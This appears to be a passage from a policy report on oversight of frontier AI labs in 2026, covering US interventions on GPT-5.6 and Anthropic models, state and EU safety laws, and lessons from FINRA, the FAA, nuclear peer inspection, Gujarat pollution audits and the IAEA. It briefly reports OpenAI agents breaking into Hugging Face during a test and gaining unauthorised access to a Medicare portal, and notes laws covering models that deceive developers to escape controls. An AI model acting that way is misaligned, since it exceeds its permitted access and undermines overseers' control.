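
The government acted earlier with OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. Before it went on sale, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to limit its launch. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Information reported that Altman told staff on 24 June that a limited preview was the best way to get to a wide release as soon as possible.

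The preview began that Friday with about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI said it sent names to the government and received feedback, while *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that customers had to be cleared first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. It also said the model was below the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's own safety framework. So the government asked for more caution than OpenAI's written rules required.

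After more testing and meetings, OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release the model to everyone on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that companies needed no permission and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

The official was formally right, since the June order rules out licensing and no law made OpenAI wait. But Commerce had just taken the best models of OpenAI's main rival offline in an evening, so a request from the same government must have been hard to refuse. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School called it a "backdoor licensing regime". OpenAI could have appealed a formal refusal, but it had received only a request.

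| | Order of 2 June | Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Delay of GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The president's authority over federal agencies | Export control law, used in a new way | None; OpenAI agreed to a request |
| Speed | About two months to finish the framework | Less than 90 minutes to comply | In place before the launch |
| What it stopped | Nothing | All customers' use of both models | General release |
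| What continued | Development and release | Training, and sales of older models | Training, internal use and a preview for about 20 organisations |
| How it ended | Still in force | Withdrawn on 30 June, after a new safeguard | General release on 9 July |

The government could order a model off the market in an evening, but it could not order a lab to hand one over for examination. This inability to monitor models helps explain why officials relied on a report from Amazon.

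### What CAISI's tests have changed

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during the delay, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer the testers' questions. Anthropic promised similar help when it got Fable 5 back. It will give government testers early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also provide staff to work beside the testers and a large allocation of computing power. CAISI is too small to test a frontier model without such help, which leaves it dependent on the company whose model it is judging.

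The GPT-5.6 case comes closest to showing that a government test changed a release. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He may have been sincere, but he also had reason to be polite. Neither OpenAI nor the government has said which changes followed from CAISI's tests. Outsiders know only that the public got the model 13 days after the first partners did.

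Fable 5 is a less encouraging case. In the weeks before its launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent a total of thousands of hours helping Anthropic attack the model's safeguards. Three days after Anthropic released the model, a different part of the government stopped it because of a report from another source. CAISI then tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that Commerce had found inadequate.

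CAISI's position within the government has weakened. Collin Burns lasted four days as its director in April before the administration replaced him over his past work for Anthropic. In May Commerce took down a web page about its testing agreements, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts. Gizmodo reported that CAISI was still expected to test models internally, but some officials thought the June order had given a new group the work that CAISI already did. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, defended CAISI that month, arguing in *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) that more of its research would make American AI more competitive.

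The administration has since renamed the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October it planned to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Closer ties could give the testers more influence over decisions, but could also make it harder for them to report that a model is safe when the White House wants it stopped, or unsafe when the White House wants it released.

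The problem for Britain's institute is that its access to models is voluntary, so companies can end it whenever they want. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly not going to let it test their new models, and it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The institute had tested Fable 5 only three months earlier.

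### Laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, and most of its requirements are for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. They must also protect whistleblowers and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

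The law also penalises a large developer that breaks its own published framework. This creates a legal duty to keep the kind of voluntary promise that labs have been weakening, but a company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed to serious dangers if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need. It lets companies design their own precautions and government bodies check their claims. The report's contributors know the field well, but some have since gone to work for the companies concerned. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author, joined Anthropic, and Ball, an adviser, joined OpenAI.

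New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives companies much less time to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on the same day, requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, this is the first such requirement in any state.

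Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and cooperate with regulators. If a model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

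The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and carry out its own evaluation of a model, including through access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Australia announced its plan on 10 November, after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal in June. A new regulator would enforce six duties on developers of the most advanced models, including independent evaluation and security controls during both development and deployment. The government expects to legislate in early 2027 but has not settled which models the law will cover (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*). It has also suggested a new criminal offence for AI companies that fail to prevent harm.

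| Law | In force | Models or companies covered | Deadlines, audits and fines | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; no compulsory audit; up to $1 million per violation | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developers, above $500 million in revenue | Incidents within 72 hours; no compulsory audit; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | None |
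| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Independent audit every year from 2028 | None; it relies on disclosure and audits |
| EU AI Act | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Strictest duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Incidents "without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
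| Australia's plan | Bill expected in early 2027 | "Most sophisticated" models; no threshold yet | "Rapid" incident reports; independent evaluation; fines not yet set | Not yet decided |

A fine of $1 million will not deter a frontier lab. Anthropic, with revenue of about $65 billion a year, takes in that much roughly every eight minutes. A European fine of 3% of its annual revenue would be almost $2 billion, which could deter it if regulators caught enough violations.

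### The enforcement record so far

Only California and the EU have had anything to enforce. By early December, the European Commission had had its enforcement powers for four months, and a serious investigation could easily take longer. Most of the large developers had already signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to meet the law's duties. Meta refused, which isn't a violation, but it has to show in some other way that it complies.

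The first public dispute over California's SB 53 arose within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for hacking, and the group argued that the company's own framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. If companies can settle such ambiguities in their own favour, a vague framework is safer for them than a precise one. Only the attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53, and he would have to persuade a court that OpenAI's reading was wrong.

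The public can't yet know how many incident reports companies have sent to California. The reports are confidential, and the state's Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing anonymized summaries in 2027.

Those summaries may leave out some of the year's worst events. SB 53 requires reports when a loss of control over a model causes death or injury, or when a catastrophe occurs, which roughly means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this greatly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test and injured nobody, so a lawyer could plausibly argue that OpenAI had nothing to report. Ziosi and colleagues call on California to ensure it receives enough information about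 serious incidents, and this case suggests that the definition of a reportable incident may need to change as well as the procedure.

SB 53 requires labs to publish how they assess their models, but the federal government withholds its own testing framework and CAISI's assessments, which are among the most important documents missing from the public record. As a result, the public can read Anthropic's lengthy assessment of Fable 5 but not the government's.

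### How far these powers reach into training

None of the three federal steps in June affected a training run. The directive came closest because it barred some of Anthropic's own staff from two finished models, but it selected them by their nationality, not their work. Both labs could still use their newest models to help build the next ones.

The laws let officials see somewhat more of how models are developed. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, which can be before training ends. The summaries of internal risks that California requires cover models that no customer has used. But the Commission's strongest powers concern a model's availability on the European market, and California can only impose fines. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to respond to the possibility that AI will fully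 automate AI research, which would happen mostly inside the labs.

A government determined to stop a training run might find a law it could stretch, as Commerce did in June, but it would first have to know about the run. The government learned of Fable 5's weakness because the model was on sale and a large customer had tested it, whereas no customer can test a model that is still in training.

What governments stop or require also depends heavily on who is in office. On the first day of his second term, Trump cancelled a Biden-era rule that made AI companies share safety test results with the government. Seventeen months later, his administration was deciding case by case who could use the newest models. The officials who took Fable 5 offline restored it within three weeks, and they could have chosen not to intervene at all.

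Laws are harder to reverse, but the state laws are not secure either. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress to override state AI laws. A bipartisan draft in June would have temporarily suspended some of them, and the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, publishing safety reports would again be voluntary for American labs, apart from anything European law still required.

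## The record of industry-funded and delegated oversight in other fields

For now, most checking of frontier labs is done by the labs themselves and by evaluators they choose and pay. Other industries have worked under similar arrangements for decades, including those overseen by FINRA and the FAA, two of the bodies that the labs cite as models in their plans.

### Where FINRA gets its power

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2011) noted that, under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a firm that trades securities for the public has to register with the SEC and, in practice, join FINRA. The SEC decides whether to register bodies like FINRA, approves their disciplinary codes, and can add, change or delete their rules. Anyone FINRA has barred can appeal to the SEC and then to a court.

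FINRA uses its powers regularly. These yearly averages come from FINRA (2009) and from FINRA's *Key Statistics*:

| | 2004–2008 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms expelled | 21 | 4 |
| People barred from the industry | 433 | 220 |
| People suspended | 396 | 340 |
| Fines | $97 million | $80 million, including repaid profits |

A body funded by its members' fees can still punish them, but FINRA does so less often than it did. Since 2008, the number of brokerages has shrunk by roughly a third, while expulsions have fallen by about four-fifths. In 2025 FINRA brought 431 cases, 22% fewer than the year before, according to a law firm's count in ThinkAdvisor (2026). Total sanctions rose to $154 million, less than Anthropic's average daily revenue.

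Critics think FINRA is too gentle with large firms. Kahn cites FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who said some big brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to obey the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that sue over investments, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but it used public records that others can check.

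### How FINRA missed Stanford and Madoff

Allen Stanford's firm sold certificates of deposit from an offshore bank. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources warned FINRA's predecessor that the certificates might be fraudulent. One was the SEC's Fort Worth office, which explained in a five-page letter why the returns were "too good to be true". The predecessor's Dallas staff cut their inquiry short because they doubted that the certificates counted as securities, and the firm paid a $10,000 fine over its advertising. Nobody sent the letter to senior managers in Washington until December 2008. Customers held about $1.5 billion of the certificates in October 2004 and about $7.2 billion when the SEC shut the scheme down in February 2009.

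Bernard Madoff's fraud was harder to catch because he ran it through an investment advisory business on a separate floor from his brokerage, and FINRA had no authority over investment advice. FINRA or its predecessor examined the brokerage at least every other year for 20 years, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. Routine examinations relied mainly on what firms told examiners, and Madoff's firm told them it had no customer accounts. Examiners noticed large, regular payments to a related company that recruited investors, but they did not pursue them. Investors lost an estimated $64 billion, counting profits that existed only on paper.

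Government examiners did no better than FINRA. A 2009 review for the SEC found that the agency's staff had failed to check Madoff's supposed trades against an independent source, so FINRA's dependence on industry money probably wasn't the main cause of its failure. A committee of FINRA board members recommended that it end its "virtual total reliance on data provided by member firms" and ask Congress for authority over investment advisers. That authority would make FINRA more powerful, but Madoff's case is a good argument for it.

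A standards body for AI could easily repeat this mistake if it may examine only the models that labs submit for release. A lab could be using its most capable model internally, and the examiners would have no right to see it.

### Copying FINRA without the statute

The labs' planned standards body, SAFA, would borrow FINRA's form without the law that gives FINRA its force.

| With the statute | Without it |
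|---|---|
| A firm must join before it can deal with the public | A lab can stay out, or leave after a bad result |
| FINRA can bar members who refuse to hand over records | A lab can refuse and stay in business |
| Expulsion ends a firm's business with the public | Expulsion ends only the lab's membership |
| The SEC can rewrite weak rules | Weak rules last as long as the members like them |
| A firm can appeal to the SEC and the courts | A startup with a grievance would have to find grounds to sue |

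Kahn, citing Bloomberg, reports that in July the Trump administration was considering putting an AI standards body under the SEC. Congress has created arrangements similar to the SEC's under other agencies, for power grid reliability in 2005 and horse racing in 2020, although Kahn calls the SEC the only federal agency with explicit power to delegate to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. Congress could do the same for AI under an agency that knows more about computers than the SEC.

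### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has the legal power that SAFA would lack. Airlines can't put a new type of aircraft into service until the agency has certified its design. But the FAA has too few engineers to check every part itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees, who stay on the company's payroll, to approve parts of the design on its behalf.

Delegation saves the government money and puts the checking in the hands of people who know the aircraft. The Department of Transportation's inspector general says the FAA has historically had an excellent safety record. But two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

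Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which affected its stability in some conditions. To compensate, the company added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor, and most pilots did not know the software existed. In both crashes the sensor failed and MCAS kept forcing the nose down. On the Indonesian flight it did so more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to pull up.

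The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by its Democratic staff, describes intense pressure on Boeing to keep up with a new Airbus model. Boeing did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, which would have brought closer attention from the FAA. The staff blamed the FAA's weak oversight on regulatory capture. The inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation system did not make Boeing's authorised staff independent enough. The FAA also had too few engineers to supervise those staff properly, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

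Even so, the inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. That process dealt poorly with new technology in an old design. Boeing had presented the MAX as the twelfth variation on an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. A lab could similarly present a much more capable model as an update to one that had already passed its tests. To prevent this, someone outside the lab would have to decide which changes need a new test.

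The FAA was also slow to use its power. It let the MAX keep flying after the first crash and grounded it three days after the second, when China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. The grounding lasted 20 months. An agency with a veto can still act late if it relies on the company it regulates for information.

Amodei's FAA-inspired plan improves on Boeing's arrangement in one respect, because an outside evaluator would review the lab's own tests. But Anthropic's framework would allow Congress to bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If Congress did so, officials who were worried about a model could do less than the FAA could have done about the 737 MAX.

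### Peer inspection in the nuclear industry

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran other American reactors saw that one more accident, at any plant, could end the whole industry. Within the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is the main account of what followed.

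INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes people who run reactors for other companies, spends days watching the plant's staff work. INPO then rates the plant and shares the rating with the heads of the other companies, but does not publish it. A chief executive with a badly run plant therefore faces pressure from peers. The industry's own insurer requires INPO membership and charges less for well-rated plants. Since 1975, federal law has also made the owners of all the reactors share the cost of a serious accident at any one of them.

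INPO gets much of its influence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can close them. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the embarrassment had little effect until 1987, when the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management had failed, and its top executives soon left.

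Rees, who drew on more than a hundred interviews, found appalling safety practices before the accident and a dramatic improvement afterwards. He thinks INPO was a major reason for the improvement. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the following decade. But the government also passed more rules and enforced them harder after 1979, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recounts. Interviews can't separate INPO's effect from the government's, though they can show that plant managers took INPO seriously.

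Frontier labs have a similar reason to watch one another, since the break-in at Hugging Face made all of them look careless, but peer inspection would be much harder for them. Most American power companies in the 1980s had a regional monopoly and lost nothing by teaching another company to run its reactor safely. OpenAI's engineers would learn how to compete with Anthropic if they spent days watching it train a model, so an INPO for AI would have to employ its own inspectors. Congress could more easily copy the rule on shared accident costs, which would give each lab a financial reason to care how carefully its rivals work.

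### The chemical industry's code

A few years after the Bhopal disaster damaged the chemical industry's reputation, its main American trade association made a code called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Companies promised to prevent pollution, operate safely and be open with their neighbours. In the early years the code required no outside inspection, and breaking it carried no real penalty.

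King and Lenox found that members improved no faster than non-members. They measured improvement using the toxic chemical emissions that factories must report to the federal government, giving more weight to more dangerous chemicals and comparing each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because companies chose whether to join. Non-members may also have copied ideas from the code, which would hide some of its benefit. Emissions are only part of safety, so the code might have prevented accidents without reducing routine pollution. Still, the association seems to have concluded that promises weren't enough, because in the 2000s it began to require certification by outside auditors.

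The chemical and nuclear industries both had a damaged reputation to protect. The nuclear industry also had inspectors, an insurer that used their ratings and a regulator that could close a plant. SAFA's founders share the reputation problem, but by early December they had announced none of the other three.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Comparisons between industries don't settle much because industries differ in so many ways. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) instead reports a controlled experiment on auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting factories to hire a certified auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. An auditor could work for the same factory for only three years in a row, and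 the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

These safeguards achieved little. Factories paid about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly $800, so many auditors were probably making up at least some of their numbers.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the others, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

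1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate of about $900.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory.
4. In the second year they paid auditors more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Towards the end, they also sent engineers to factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' false readings tended to fall between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract little attention.

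| Particle readings just under the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Measured by independent engineers | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from hiring better people.

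The factories then polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, reports a 28% reduction. Most of it was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this convincingly. The regulator kept its harshest punishments for factories far above the limit, so the others had less to fear from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, it had used such punishments on about one factory in ten, cutting off their water or electricity.

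Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each of the four changes contributed, because they introduced the first three together. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have started taking bribes too. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state.

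### What this means for evaluators that labs pay

Anthropic chose Accenture as an evaluator and pays it, much as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors under the old system. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) compares audits in many industries and warns that an audit may be no better than a self-assessment if the company picks the auditor, pays for the audit and decides its scope.

That does not mean Accenture or METR files false reports. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which few of Gujarat's auditors did with their clients. Evaluators with a public reputation also have more to lose than a small firm selling cheap audits. But Gujarat's auditors were certified professionals too, and their reports depended heavily on who hired them.

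*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that evaluators disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before moving between a lab and an auditor. These rules are sensible, but the lab would still be the paying customer. Gujarat's rules on certification and rotation failed, and they too had left the factory as the customer.

A central fund would be the easiest of Gujarat's reforms to copy, and Anthropic says it would prefer pooled or government funding. Random assignment is harder because there are so few qualified evaluators, and they need time to learn how a lab works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work, and longer assignments would suit AI.

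Repeating the measurements would be the hardest part. A second team could check whether a model can break into a given computer system if the lab had kept the exact version the first team tested. A judgement about whether a lab is losing control of its models would be much harder to repeat, since two honest experts might disagree. Bonuses for accuracy would work only for tests with a clear right answer. For everything else, a second evaluator could read the full evidence and publish its own opinion.

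### The conditions behind the successes

| | Could a company avoid inspection? | Did inspectors collect their own evidence? | Could a regulator stop the business or product? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | No | Too little | Yes | Regular discipline, but two huge frauds missed |
| FAA and Boeing | No | In part; Boeing's staff did many of the checks | Yes | A good record, then two crashes |
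| INPO | Only by losing its insurance | Yes | Yes | Much safer plants, with help from stricter regulation |
| Responsible Care, early years | Yes | No | Not for breaking the code | No faster improvement than outside the code |
| Gujarat, old system | No | Often not | Yes | Widespread false reports |
| Gujarat, new system | No | Yes | Yes | Honest reports and less pollution |

Most of the failures, as well as the successes, had compulsory inspection and a powerful regulator. INPO and the reformed audits also had inspectors who saw the evidence for themselves and did not need the company's approval to keep their jobs. Six cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest that giving a standards body a veto would not be enough if it still relied on the labs' own test results.

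Some of these industries' methods are also hard to copy in frontier AI because it has only about five labs. FINRA can expel four brokerages in a year without most investors noticing, but shutting out one frontier lab would disrupt millions of customers and perhaps the government's own work, so the labs might reasonably doubt that a regulator would do it. Cheating is also harder to detect among so few labs. Duflo and colleagues could see suspicious readings bunched under the limit because they had hundreds of factories to compare.

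But close inspection is affordable when there are few labs. The NRC keeps its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant and reassigns them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Unlike Amodei's embedded evaluators, they work for the government, and the plant cannot remove them.

The speed of AI development is a bigger obstacle. INPO inspects a plant about every two years, and the plant changes little in between. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra by mid-September. An inspector on INPO's schedule would miss several generations of models.

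AI also has no long record of accidents. Aviation and nuclear regulators have collected reports of small failures for decades, which help them spot a dangerous pattern before anyone dies. Insurers use similar records to set their prices. A company insuring frontier labs today would struggle to tell whether a lab had avoided accidents through care or luck, so insurance could not yet put the kind of pressure on labs that it puts on nuclear plants. Incident reports would gradually build that record, but insurers would need to see the details, and labs report incidents to California in confidence.

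## The record of international inspection and agreements in other fields

Inspectors can work inside every American nuclear plant because US law lets their agency close one. No agency has that power over governments, so an international agreement depends on countries to let inspectors in and to punish other countries that cheat. Altman's proposals borrow from both aviation and the IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate. The treaties on biological weapons and the ozone layer are a useful comparison because neither has its own inspectors, but only the ozone treaty worked.

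### How the IAEA checks declared material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The method resembles a financial audit. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium each plant holds. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, fit seals and cameras, and check that what came in, minus what went out, equals what is left. They look above all for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

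IAEA inspection has worked well for the nuclear material that countries declare. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history written for the US Department of Energy, found no significant diversion of declared material under an NPT agreement. But a correct declaration can still leave material out. Although the IAEA had the right to check that declarations were complete as well as correct, it mostly checked the declared material until the 1990s.

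Iraq took advantage of this. At its Tuwaitha research centre, inspectors visited three declared facilities while Iraqi scientists separated plutonium and experimented with enriching uranium in other buildings on the same site. Larger plants stood elsewhere in the country. The rules had several gaps that helped Iraq:

- Inspectors could routinely go only to agreed points inside declared facilities.
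- A country did not have to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could legally build most of one in secret.
- Iraq produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate that was not pure enough to count.
- Countries that sold Iraq specialised equipment did not have to tell the IAEA.

The agency could demand a "special inspection" of an undeclared site only if it had a compelling case, and governments that were tracking Iraq's purchases did not give it the locations it needed. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave them much wider access.

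In 1997 the agency's Board approved the Additional Protocol, which closed many of these gaps. Under it, inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, and countries report far more about their nuclear industry, including exports of some equipment. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces outside declared plants and test the dust for traces of secret nuclear work. But joining is voluntary, and of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in June 2025, 144 also had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA.

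The reform took six years, about the time between GPT-3 and GPT-6. An AI inspectorate that discovered a gap in its rules would have to close it faster.

Inspection is much easier when a government wants to prove that it is complying. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 without mentioning that it had built nuclear weapons. Inspectors asked about a test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, hidden under a concrete pad used for vehicle repairs. Their questions helped lead South Africa to admit in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six bombs. It then let inspectors go wherever they asked and interview former staff.

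### North Korea's exit

The IAEA reports violations but has little power to punish them. Its Board must refer non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly, and had dealt with six such cases by 2022, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022). The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision.

In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one batch. Dust and plutonium samples showed that there had been several batches. American satellite images then revealed two disguised buildings that looked like stores for nuclear waste. North Korea refused to allow a special inspection of them, and in April 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors referred the case to the UN Security Council.

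The UN Security Council asked North Korea to comply, but North Korea did not. In 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze of the country's main nuclear site, and inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. When the deal collapsed in December 2002, North Korea cut the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered the inspectors out. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT the next month. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the Council expressed "concern" that April. It did not impose sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb and more than 13 years after the first referral.

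Inspectors returned to North Korea in 2007 and left for the last time in 2009. In April 2026 Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, put the country's arsenal at "a few dozen warheads" (Blackburn, 2026). The agency can still learn a lot from outside the country. In August it identified a new enrichment plant by comparing satellite images with photographs from North Korean state media (ExchangeMonitor, 2026).

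North Korea was a failure of enforcement, though it is often cited as a failure of inspection. Inspectors caught a false declaration within months, with weaker legal powers than the Additional Protocol would later give them. A treaty on AI could have excellent monitoring and fail in the same way if its members had not agreed beforehand on what would happen to a violator.

### Inspections in Iran in 2026

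On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined in nine days later. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

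According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not seen it since the bombing began. They had returned to most of the undamaged sites by February 2026, PBS reported, but another American and Israeli attack on 28 February stopped their work. Between then and mid-November they inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

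Iran says monitoring cannot resume while the US president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and point out that inspectors have long been ready to return (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026).

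Iran has an obvious motive for hiding the uranium, but its enemies have also twice bombed sites it had declared. Any government would notice that a list of facilities for inspectors can also serve as a list of targets. The same fear could arise over AI, because telling a rival where a country's largest data centres are and how they are protected would give it information useful for sabotage.

In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, and Russia and China voted against (Al-Monitor, 2026). Both have a veto in the Council, so either could block new penalties. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, also have vetoes, so if the Council had to enforce an AI treaty, either could block action against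 itself.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975. It allows work on dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of violating it can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

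The Soviet Union ratified the treaty while secretly expanding its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

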